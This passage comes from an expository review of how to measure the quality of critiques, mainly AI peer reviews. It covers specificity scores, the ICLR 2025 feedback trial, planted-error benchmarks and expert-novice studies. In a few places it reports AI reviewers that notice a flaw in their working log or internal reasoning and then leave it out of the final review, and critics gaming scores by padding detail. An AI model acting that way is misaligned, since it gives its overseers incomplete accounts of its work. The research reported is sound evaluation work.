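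Sadallah and colleagues then compared one human review and one GPT-4 review for each of 20 papers. A smaller language model they had trained to apply the scale gave the human comments an average of 2.92 for grounding and specificity and the GPT-4 comments 2.43, a significant difference. When the paper's first author scored the same comments by hand, the averages were 3.28 and 2.91, and the difference was not significant. The human comments also scored higher on two of the other three qualities when the model scored them. They scored higher on all three by hand, but none of those differences was significant.

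This is modest evidence that human reviewers are more specific. The significance test treated the 142 comments as independent, though they came from only 40 reviews, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. GPT-4 is also an old model, and it wrote only 47 comments on the 20 papers, about half as many as the human reviewers. In Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the AI reviews contained more points than the human ones, so the GPT-4 reviews are a poor guide to later systems' reviews.

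### Measuring shared information

Ratings of specificity depend on what raters take "specific" to mean. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) measure it without asking anyone to judge it. They reason that two people who review a paper independently have only the paper in common. If one review helps to predict the contents of the other, beyond what anyone could guess about reviews in general, both must contain information about that paper. Stock remarks don't help because they are equally likely whatever the paper contains.

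Call the critique being scored *x* and the other reviewer's critique *y*. The score, known as pointwise mutual information, is

log P(*y* given *x*) − log P(*y*)

where P(*y*) is the probability of the second critique before reading the first. Suppose that one in 50 reviews of drug trials objects to uncounted dropouts. After reading D, a good predictor might raise the chance that a second reviewer makes this objection to one in two. If the second reviewer does make it, D earns the logarithm of 0.5/0.02, or 25, which is about 4.6 bits in base 2. B has no bearing on dropouts, so the chance stays at one in 50 and B earns nothing. Averaging such scores over many papers gives an estimate of the mutual information between the two sets of reviews.

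Xu and colleagues use a language model as the predictor. It estimates the probability of each successive piece of the second review, once with the first review in its prompt and once without. Multiplying the probabilities within each run gives the probability of the whole text. Because two reviews can also resemble each other in style, GPT-4o first rewrites both as standardized summaries. Xu and colleagues call this measure GEM. In a version called GEM-S, the prompt also includes the paper's abstract both times, so a critic gets no credit for merely revealing the topic.

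To test the measure, they altered human reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2023 and recorded how the scores changed. They did the same with a GPT-4o judge that rated reviews directly. The changes below are in standard deviations.

| Alteration | GPT-4o judge | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.41 |
| Substitute an AI review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.57 |
| Add the same meaningless sentences to every review | +0.11 | −0.07 |

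The judge was better than GEM-S at detecting deleted sentences, but it gave higher scores to reviews by an AI that had never seen the full paper than to reviews by people assigned to read it. It also scored padded reviews slightly higher, whereas GEM-S did neither. On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, the two did about equally well, with correlations to an instructor's grades of 0.54 for the judge and 0.48 for GEM-S.

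Xu and colleagues then scored AI reviews of the ICLR papers. Several large models beat the human average on both GEM and GEM-S. But when the predictor also received a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated, human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models were repeating limitations the authors had already admitted, which human reviewers tend not to do. Such a comment passes the swap test because it applies to few other papers, but it tells the authors nothing new.

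The measure gives a reviewer no credit for finding a serious flaw that everyone else missed, and it rewards two reviewers who misread a paper in the same way. The comparison reviews also have to come from people. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o had written all of them, it might unfairly receive the highest score.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, turned a similar idea into something close to a working swap test. They show a language model two texts and ask whether both are about the same source. The score is the share of genuine pairs the model identifies correctly, plus the same share for mismatched pairs, minus 1. Correct answers on 80% of the genuine pairs and 70% of the mismatched ones give a score of 0.5, while guessing gives 0 on average. Generic texts should score low because their genuine pairs are hard to distinguish from mismatched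 ones.

Robertson and Koyejo tried this on texts by AI writers, some told to do the task faithfully and others told to distort the content or make little effort. For most translations and summaries, a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one bad text 70% to 77% of the time. For reviews of 100 ICLR papers the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. They attribute the low figure to compression, since a review is about a twentieth as long as the paper. Two good reviewers can also raise entirely different problems. The method did better when they averaged over many reviews, and ranked the faithful writers above the bad ones. The same model ranked them the wrong way round when asked which review was better without seeing the paper.

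Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a critic could still raise this score by adding details from the paper, whether or not they matter. Adding "200 patients" to critique B exploits the same loophole.

### The ICLR 2025 experiment

The largest attempt to make critiques more specific took place at ICLR 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that critiqued the human reviewers' reviews. The system looked for vague comments, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks, though most of its feedback was about vagueness. Several copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted suggestions, merged them and removed the trivial ones. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the feedback, which the reviewer was free to ignore. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the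 study in 2026.

Before reviewing began, Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. Reviewers submitted 44,831 reviews, of which 22,467 were eligible. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of these. It found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and its suggestions for the remaining 829 failed automatic quality checks.

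Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure leaves out eligible reviews that received no feedback, many of which were already well written, while the control group includes such reviews. But even if nobody had updated any of the reviews left out, the rate among all eligible reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group, so the feedback did cause more reviewers to revise.

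In the randomized comparison, reviews eligible for feedback grew by 21 words on average and control reviews grew by 7, so eligibility added about 14 words. That average includes the many reviewers who ignored the feedback. Reviewers who updated after receiving feedback added an average of 80 words, but they chose to revise. Those who had submitted early were more likely to do so, so the revisers may have been more conscientious to begin with. Authors also wrote 6% longer replies to eligible reviews. The acceptance rate did not change significantly.

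Extra words are not the same as specificity, as some of Thakkar and colleagues' examples show:

- One reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for one version, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Four more words made the question specific.
- Another had objected that some theorems rest on a strong assumption. The revised comment cites earlier work that does without the assumption and asks what makes it hard to remove here.
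- A third had complained that the paper covered only image classification. The system suggested two questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The comment more than doubled in length, but its criticism would still fit most papers on image classification.

Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare the original and revised versions of reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But all 100 cases came from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. An AI judge estimated that reviewers adopted fewer than one in five suggestions overall. The comparison also left out revisions from the control group, so unprompted revisions might have been preferred just as often.

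*Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a summary by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues on the conference's blog, lists improvements in specificity among the results. The evidence for this is these 100 selected reviews and the examples. The randomized groups differed in how often reviewers revised and how much reviewers and authors wrote, but nobody measured how specific each group's reviews were.

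### What the reviewers thought of it

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR 2025 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated the feedback 4.5 for relevance, slightly but significantly above neutral, and 3.9 for being constructive, no different from neutral. More than half said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the experiment, so reviewers who had engaged with the feedback were probably more likely to answer the survey.

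Several interviewees complained that the advice against vagueness was itself vague. One called it a checklist. Another said, "If you're going to tell me 'to be more detailed,' then tell me how." A third had asked the authors for an additional experiment and explained why they should run it, but the system told him to ask why they hadn't. More experienced respondents were less likely to have revised.

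Much of the feedback would fail the swap test. For example, a request to say which part is unclear fits any comment that calls something unclear. One interviewee still found such hints helpful, because he had read the paper and could supply the missing details himself. A reviewer with nothing more specific in mind could only respond to the same prompt by writing a longer comment.

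## Finding and locating errors

A critic can quote exactly the right sentence and still be wrong about it. Finding an error involves detection (noticing that something is wrong), error localization (naming the place where the error lies) and diagnosis (saying correctly what the error is and why it is one). The five critics of the drug-trial report got to different points with its main flaw, the 40 dropouts left out of the drug's results:

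| Critique | Reports a problem | Names the right place | Explains the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear report, add detail on methods | Barely | No | No |
| B: small sample, run a larger trial | Yes, a different one | No | No |
| C: 45 of 60 is 70%, correct it (false) | Yes, one that doesn't exist | Yes, the third sentence | No |
| D: counts only the 60 who finished | Yes | Yes, the third sentence | No, only describes it |
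| E: leaves out the 40 dropouts, report all 100 | Yes | Yes, the third sentence | Yes |

Anyone who scored these critiques by location alone would give C the same credit as E.

In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) scored detection and diagnosis separately for 14 models that handle both text and images. They used AI models to turn existing exam-style questions into 3,146 flawed ones, for example by attaching the wrong picture, and did not warn the tested models about the flaws. GPT-5.1 pointed out only 31.7% of the flaws, but its diagnoses of those averaged 1.79 out of 2. Models in the Qwen3-VL family pointed out 53% to 60% and diagnosed them less well. Each model's diagnosis score covers only the flaws it pointed out, which favors models that report only obvious flaws. Models often identified a flaw during their internal reasoning but then answered as if the question were sound.

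### Detection rate and false-flag rate

The detection rate is the share of known errors that a critic reports. The false-flag rate is the share of the problems a critic reports that are not errors. Suppose a paper contains ten known errors. One critic reports five problems, of which four are real, so its detection rate is 4/10, or 40%, and its false-flag rate is 1/5, or 20%. Another critic reports 40 problems, of which eight are real, so both its rates are 80%. The second critic finds four more errors than the first but also reports 31 more false alarms.

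A critic can easily improve its detection rate or its false-flag rate at the expense of the other. A critic that flagged every sentence would catch almost every error, and one that flagged only the error it was surest of would seldom be wrong. Many AI papers call the detection rate "recall" and replace the false-flag rate with "precision", which is one minus that rate.

### Planting errors

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper, so nobody can work out what share of them a critic found. Researchers get around this by planting errors themselves. Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, cite experiments from 1998 onwards in which flawed papers often got past human reviewers. They wrote 13 short computer-science papers, each with one deliberate error, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors when they counted its best answer from several attempts. Eight other models of the time found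 none. The method has since become standard, and it works like this:

1. **Choose a work.** It should be sound to begin with, because a critic that reports a genuine error instead of the planted one will seem to have failed. It should also be recent, so that an AI critic is unlikely to have seen the original in training.
2. **Insert an error.** The change has to create a mistake that a reader could find. In the drug-trial report, changing 75% to 70% would do so. Changing 45 patients to 48 and 75% to 80% would not, because the new figures agree with each other.
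3. **Collect the critique.** Researchers can ask for a general review or tell the critic to look for errors. In a pilot, Liu and Shah got much more useful answers from GPT-4 with targeted questions than with a request to write a review.
4. **Match the critique to the error.** Researchers can require the critic to name the right place, give the right explanation, or both. They usually leave the matching to an AI judge.
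5. **Check a clean copy.** The critic also reviews the unaltered work. Anything it reports there is either a genuine flaw or a false flag, and someone has to decide which.

Clean copies can also test the judge. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gave their AI judge reviews of unaltered papers, and it correctly classified them as finding no planted error 99.9% of the time. It identified only 86.8% of true detections, so its detection counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

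### Reviews of papers with broken reasoning

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) left out the matching step. It introduced faults into a paper's reasoning and measured whether the AI review changed.

Dycke and Gurevych started with 133 papers from AI and language-technology conferences. For each paper, a language model traced which conclusions supported the main finding and which results supported those conclusions. It then broke one link by overstating the finding, adding an unsupported claim to a conclusion, or altering a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. In one paper, it changed a claim to outperform text-only systems and earlier speech systems into a claim to outperform all existing models. They also made control copies with harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British.

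Twelve AI reviewers, each a different combination of model and method, reviewed the original and altered papers. Dycke and Gurevych compared each review of an altered paper with the review of the original on overall score, share of positive statements and attention to soundness. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits on any of these measures.

To check that the test could detect a reaction, the researchers paraphrased one model's reviews of the original papers, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. These artificial reviews differed significantly on all three measures. But they were otherwise unchanged, which made the differences easier to detect than in real reviews. Real reviews changed a great deal even after harmless edits. Depending on the reviewer, only 27% to 57% of the points in two such reviews appeared in both.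 If a reviewer caught the flaw in only a few papers, that variation could hide the effect.

*ProReviewer* (2026) reports a more direct test on 115 of the altered papers, in which a system earned credit if its list of weaknesses mentioned the planted error. Four systems mentioned it in 15% to 27% of cases. In some failures, the system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. The two studies also used different models, and newer ones have replaced all those that Dycke and Gurevych tested, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

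### The FLAWS benchmark

A model that writes a full review has to cover novelty, clarity and much else, so it may leave out errors it could find if it looked for them. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) asked models only to find errors.

Xi and colleagues took machine-learning papers accepted to a 2025 conference and had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 list each paper's main claims. The same model then rewrote one or more passages to undermine one of the claims. A fresh copy of the model searched for each error, and Xi and colleagues discarded the ones it found. Other filters removed errors that were invalid or looked too easy. Of the 9,154 errors GPT 5 wrote, 468 remained after filtering. The benchmark has 713 paper-error pairs.

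Five models read the altered papers and returned up to ten suspicious excerpts, ranked by importance. A model got credit if any of its excerpts matched a passage affected by the error.

| Model | Found with one excerpt | Found with up to three | Found with up to ten | Excerpts usually returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
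| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT 5 and Grok 4 scored almost the same on their first excerpt. Much of GPT 5's later lead comes from returning about twice as many excerpts. Xi and colleagues did not measure false flags, so the benchmark can't show how much of that extra text was worth reading.

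The rates are low partly because the filters deliberately removed errors that the planting model could find. This also put GPT 5 at a disadvantage on the errors it had planted itself. It found 30.9% of those and 44.0% of the ones Gemini planted. But the scoring was lenient about diagnosis. A model had to return the right text but did not have to explain what was wrong with it, so C would have passed. All five models have since been superseded.

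### Requiring the right explanation

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. A comment counted only if it quoted the altered text and an AI judge agreed that its explanation matched the planted error. C would pass the first check but fail the second.

Of the complete reviewing systems tested on papers from eight fields, the best was OpenAIReview, an open-source program, running on GPT-5.5. It found 71.6% of the errors in 24 papers. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, so it can compare a passage with something many pages earlier. When GPT-5.5 was given the whole paper with a single prompt instead, it found 59.8%.

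The program helped most with errors that take some context to see. Detection rose from 67.0% to 83.3% for false claims and from 67.0% to 85.2% for flawed experiments. A summary of earlier pages is little help when the mistake is within a single equation, such as a flipped sign, and detection of these small changes to the mathematics rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%.

When Nguyen and colleagues pooled the findings of six models running in OpenAIReview, the detection rate reached 83.3%. They didn't measure false flags on these papers. They also ran a public version of OpenAIReview, where users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. An AI judge attributed 38.5% of the dislikes to comments that reported a nonexistent problem. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so we can't calculate a false-flag rate from the votes.

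The best-known commercial products did not necessarily do well. Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the errors, fewer than GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. However, Reviewer3 reports only five to ten high-priority comments per paper, and the detection rate does not measure how well it chooses which errors to report.

### Both rates together

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured error detection and false flags in the same experiment. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made one clean copy and three altered copies of each. They planted 357 errors of four types, each at three levels of severity: citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues. A subtle numerical error might change 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body, while a blatant one changed the number of dwarf galaxies from 14 to 140.

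Three of the twelve reviewing systems were single models given the same one-sentence request for a referee report. On astrophysics, GPT-5.5 detected 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%. The gap between the best and the worst was 49 percentage points, and on machine learning it was 53. One model's results are therefore a poor guide to what other AI reviewers can do, even those released within months of it. Newer models have since replaced all three.

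The prompt also mattered. Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a 471-word version that lists the kinds of error to look for, and a version of nearly 6,000 words that also explains how to look for them. The table gives each detection rate, followed in brackets by the false-flag rate on clean copies.

| Field and model | One sentence | 471 words | Nearly 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
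| Astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| Astrophysics, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 63.9% (9.2%) | 76.1% (21.4%) | 81.1% (13.0%) |
| Machine learning, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% (5.9%) | 65.9% (10.9%) | 72.2% (11.5%) |
| Machine learning, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% (3.5%) | 48.9% (21.4%) | 51.1% (22.7%) |

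The highest detection rate was 81.1%, for GPT-5.5 with the longest prompt on machine-learning papers. The 471-word prompt raised every detection rate but also every false-flag rate. On astrophysics, the longest prompt brought false flags back down, while Claude and Gemini kept their gains in detection. Critics can therefore improve on one rate without getting worse on the other, but a reader needs both rates to tell when this has happened.

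A false-flag rate can also rise while the number of false flags falls. On clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false flags out of 131 with the one-sentence prompt and 9 out of 69 with the longest. The rate rose because the model reported far fewer general issues, which were rarely wrong.

### Tools and mathematics

Claude Code is a program in which Claude can open files and run code. With the one-sentence prompt, it only read the paper and replied, and it detected 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, compared with 36.7% for the same model without tools. With the longest prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and detected 61.0%, compared with 53.3% for the model alone. This advantage came from errors in numbers and mathematics, which a script can check.

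A critic may need to read the cited paper to catch a citation error. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, downloads them automatically. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training covered that literature well enough for them to spot a misattribution.

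Mathematics flags were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of mathematics flags on clean astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers were judged false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. However, Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematics flags, and some of its verdicts may be wrong.

The overall false-flag rates may also be too low. Before judging any flags, Zubeldia and colleagues used a model to remove points that were tentative or open to interpretation, so a vague, unjustified complaint would not count against a critic. The three AI judges for general issues agreed only moderately with each other, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58. The detection results are better supported, since one of the researchers checked 132 detection verdicts for a single paper without seeing the judges' answers and agreed with 127 of them.

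### Errors of omission

The drug-trial report leaves out whether the people who judged improvement knew which patients had taken the drug. If they knew, their hopes for the drug could have influenced their judgment. No sentence in the report contains this flaw, so a critic can find it only by knowing that a trial report should include this information.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors of this kind. He first inserted ten errors into each of ten psychology papers by altering the text, but the models caught them too easily. He then made the set harder by deleting text as well, including the sentence that explained how one study calculated its main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5 and the other leading models he tested.

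All the systems together caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times caught no more than running it once, so the gain from combining systems came from differences between them. But a reader of the pooled critiques would also have to read every system's false flags, which Litvak did not count. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and the authors' assurance that they had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

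*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a simpler test of the same weakness. Three models checked lists of acceptable answers after researchers had either removed two correct answers or added two wrong ones. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers. The two smaller models noticed only 10% and 15% of the missing correct answers, and the largest noticed 37.5%. But on complete lists, the largest model proposed about five unnecessary additions per list, while the smaller models proposed about one, so at least some of its advantage may have come from suggesting more answers.

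A critic can check whether a listed answer is wrong by considering only that answer, but to check whether anything is missing, it has to think of everything that belongs there. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, explains the difference this way and suggests that a source document can supply the items to check for. In the neurology study, the list of key points given to GPT-4o supplied them.

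Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did poorly at identifying deleted passages even with the original document beside the edited one, a task that a simple comparison of the two texts would solve. The test used plain deletions and models that are now more than a year old.

AI critics also say that information is missing when the paper contains it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports 37 such cases in AI reviews of Nature-family papers, where the information was sometimes in another section or in the supplementary material. The researchers attribute these errors to the way AI reviewers summarize long documents when they run out of context space, which can discard details they later ask for. An author can quickly refute such a comment by pointing to the page, but an overseer who hasn't read the whole paper may believe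 it.

Most planted-error studies cover omissions poorly because omissions are hard to score. Nguyen and colleagues required a critic to quote the altered text, which is impossible when the text has been deleted. Zubeldia and colleagues did delete some things, such as a term in an equation, but that leaves a wrong equation for the critic to find. They excluded missing controls because it is often unclear whether a study needed one. A control, such as the placebo group in the drug trial, is a comparison that rules out another explanation, and it can take an expert to judge whether one is missing.

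### Errors in more than one place

Some errors have more than one location. If a paper's abstract mentions 140 galaxies and its body mentions 14, a critic could reasonably quote either. The flaw in the third sentence of the drug-trial report also undermines the conclusion in the fourth. E refers only to the third sentence, but a critic who objected to the conclusion for the same reason would be equally correct.

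Which critics get credit depends on the matching rule. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rule, a critic who spotted the contradiction about the galaxies but quoted only the unaltered number would fail. Xi and colleagues instead had a model list every passage that the planted error affected, and accepted any of them. This is fairer to critics who find a different part of the error, but it also makes lucky matches more likely, so Xi and colleagues limited the number and length of the excerpts.

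Errors that span two passages can be harder to find than errors within one sentence, even when they are more serious. In the machine-learning papers that Zubeldia and colleagues studied, the leading systems detected 71% of the general issues labeled subtle, which included typos and repeated words, but only 45% of those labeled clear, such as a methods section that contradicts the results. To find a contradiction like this, the critic must remember one passage when it reaches the other.

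### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones authors make. A language model usually writes them, and they may not fit the surrounding text. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their planted contradictions. The readers judged that 34% did not flow from the neighboring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Nguyen and colleagues are also concerned that AI models may plant the kinds of mistakes that AI critics easily notice.

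Teo and colleagues also tested their reviewing system on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. The system had caught more than 70% of the planted errors that contradicted a paper's main claims, but it identified the reason for withdrawal in only 16% of the withdrawn papers, or 26% when the judge also accepted a similar concern. The gap doesn't cleanly measure how much harder natural errors are to find, because the planted errors were in AI papers, while most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. Some withdrawal notes were also vague. One said only that a particular lemma had a flaw, and when a review questioned that lemma, the judge did not count it as an exact match.

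Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. Xi and colleagues kept only errors that a capable model had missed, and nobody filters natural errors this way. Some planted errors are not errors. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand, they judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. A critic that correctly ignored the invalid ones would lose credit.

For these reasons, a detection rate is useful for comparing critics on one set of errors but not for comparing results from different sets. An overseer also can't use it to estimate what share of the errors in a real paper a critic will miss. That would require knowing how common each type of error is in real papers. Litvak suggests estimating this from what AI reviewers find. If they catch only a tenth of the planted errors of some type, one could assume that real papers contain ten times as many as the reviewers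 report. He points out that the calculation fails for any type that no system catches, because there is nothing to multiply.

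## Depth and what experts see

A critic can correctly identify, locate and explain an error that hardly matters. If the drug-trial report had misspelled "placebo", a critic could do all of this without addressing whether the drug works. People who call a critique deep usually mean that it goes beyond such minor faults, but they seldom say what it should address instead. Studies of expertise help answer that question, because experts and beginners often notice different things in the same material.

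### Sorting physics problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight physics doctoral students, who served as the experts, and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without solving any.

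The undergraduates and the doctoral students both made between eight and nine groups on average, and both sorted the problems much the same way when they repeated the task. But the undergraduates grouped problems about the same objects, and described one group as "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students grouped problems that the same law would solve, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems had little wording in common and would look different in a diagram. They also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30. Chi and colleagues suggest that the doctoral students had to work further into each problem before they could see which law applied.

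To test this reading of the results, the researchers wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in the final question, which changed the law needed to solve them. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems by object, while a physics professor sorted them by law and differed from the researchers' classification on only one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by law but split the groups again by object.

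Two further results are closer to what a critic does. Chi and colleagues asked two physicists and two novices what in each problem had led them to their approach. The novices named things in the text, such as friction and gravity. The physicists mostly named features they had to infer, for example that the situation had a "before and after", or that no outside force acted on it. In a separate task, people circled the words that helped them decide how hard a problem was. Experts circled fewer words than novices did, and the novices had circled nearly all of those words too. The experts inferred more from less of the text, as a critic must do to notice that a trial report omits who judged the patients' improvement.

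These were small studies, and some of the comparisons rest on one or two people. Later work also makes the contrast less sharp. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that experts relied mainly on the underlying principle when they judged whether two problems had similar solutions, but that superficial resemblances still made their judgments worse. Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three introductory classes in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* and got different results, so the original eight undergraduates may not represent beginners in general. A textbook problem also has one governing law, whereas a research paper can fail in several unrelated ways at once.

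### Revising a text

Hayes, Flower and colleagues (1987) asked writers to think aloud as they revised. In their account, a reviser decides what revision involves, reads the text for problems, and then chooses what to do about each one. At the first step, students mostly took revision to be about sentences, while experienced writers took it to be about the whole text. As they read, students were also less likely to work out the gist, the writer's intentions and what readers would need. Someone who has not asked what a text is for can correct its spelling but is unlikely to notice that it is written for the wrong audience.

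Hayes, Flower and colleagues also separated detection from diagnosis. A reviser who senses that something is wrong with a paragraph can rewrite it, but recognizing a familiar kind of fault lets the reviser choose a remedy. Becker, in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, describes an experiment in which schoolchildren chose cards with ready-made comments on their own sentences. They couldn't explain their choices, and their revisions usually didn't improve the writing.

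Becker also recounts a 1986 study by the same group around Flower and Hayes that complicates the use of planted errors. The researchers planted problems in a coach's letter to a colleague about college sports, then had students, teachers and professional writers turn it into a handout for first-year students. The expert writers detected only 58% of the problems, but 91% were gone from their finished versions. The researchers offered two explanations. Once experts found a problem with the whole text, they gave it priority and stopped looking for smaller ones. And when a passage had many problems, they found it more efficient to rewrite it than to list them. The students had more trouble detecting the planted problems and introduced new ones.

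The most useful comment a critic could give the coach is that the letter addresses the wrong reader, and fixing that might also remove most of the smaller problems. Yet that critic could have a lower detection rate than one who listed half a dozen awkward phrases.

### Diagnosing patients

Chi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that expert doctors assign a case to a general category, which helps them form hypotheses. In a 1984 study, Feltovich and colleagues asked people with different amounts of training in children's heart disease to diagnose cases while thinking aloud. Beginners mostly knew the textbook version of each disease, and could settle too early on one that fitted the first few findings. Specialists were better able to consider a set of diseases that produce similar findings, and to use the details that tell them apart.

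A critic of the drug trial faces a similar task. The gap between 75% and 60% could come from the drug, from chance, from the missing dropouts, or from hopeful judges who knew which patients had taken the drug. Critic B considered only chance.

### Level, support and priority

From these studies we can separate three properties that people run together when they call a critique deep:

- **Level** is what the criticism is about, from the wording of a sentence up to the reasoning, the conclusion or the purpose of the whole work. Physicists who sorted by law were working at a higher level than students who sorted by object.
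- **Support** is what the critic offers to show that the criticism is right. The schoolchildren who picked a card but couldn't explain their choice had a criticism without support.
- **Priority** is whether the critic picks out what matters most. The expert writers who stopped hunting for small problems once they had found a large one were exercising it.

D and E criticize the drug trial at the same level, since both are about which patients the authors counted, but only E supports the criticism. C is about a single figure and relies on a false calculation. B is about the trial's design, which is a higher level than C's, but someone who sent the authors only B would have got the priority wrong.

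A rater can score level and support one critique point at a time, but has to consider the critique as a whole to score priority. The rater can't judge whether it was right to lead with the sample size without knowing what else was wrong with the trial. Sadler's worry about breaking a judgment into parts applies most strongly to priority.

### When expert comments are too abstract

Experts may see more in a work without being better at telling a learner about it. In *Commenting on Writing*, Cho, Schunn and Charney collected students' comments on classmates' papers in three psychology courses, and had an experienced instructor comment on the papers from one of the undergraduate courses. They examined both the type of comments and how helpful they seemed, because comments can differ in content and still be equally useful. The students wrote shorter comments, but length alone is a weak indicator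 of level, support or priority.

Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) raised a more direct objection in *Bothered by Abstraction*. They had experts and beginners explain to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts' instructions contained more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones, and the novices they taught did worse at the task than those taught by beginners. A novice in Chi and colleagues' study may show why. Asked to say everything he could about inclined-plane problems, he mentioned conservation of energy, but only as one more fact. The experts mentioned it as something to use, and one gave the conditions under which it applies. Telling the novice that a problem is "really about energy" would not have told him how to solve it.

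The same experiments also provide much of the answer to this objection. When the novices moved on to a different circuit task, those who had learned from experts did better. Abstract comments helped less with the first task but more with the next one, so the objection is strongest when an author only needs to fix the current paper by a deadline. High-level criticism can also be concrete. For example, E criticizes the reasoning behind the whole trial with a percentage that anyone can check. Experts may leave out this kind of detail because they no longer need it themselves, but they could add that support without lowering the level of their criticism.

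### Noted, corrected or explained

The simplest measures of depth score support. Denison, Bate and Thompson (2016), in *Tablet versus paper marking in assessment*, describe a three-category scale that Glover and colleagues developed for science tutors' written comments:

1. The tutor acknowledges an issue but offers no advice on correcting it.
2. The tutor gives the correct answer and corrective advice.
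3. The tutor also explains why the student's answer was wrong, and gives advice for the future.

D belongs in the first category, and E best fits the third. C would belong in the second if its figure were right. The scale suits marking because a tutor usually knows the answer. It ignores level, so a tutor can reach the top category by explaining why the possessive "its" has no apostrophe.

Denison and colleagues found no validated scale for scoring short comments from practical exams in which medical students perform a series of clinical tasks, so they created one. Scores run from 1, for vague praise or a remark on appearance, to 5, for an objective appraisal with a suggestion for improvement. A score of 2 means that the examiner described the performance or suggested an improvement, but not both. Handwritten comments averaged 2.18 and comments typed on a tablet 2.41. The new scale makes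 finer distinctions among brief comments, but no longer requires the examiner to explain why anything was wrong.

### The parts of an argument

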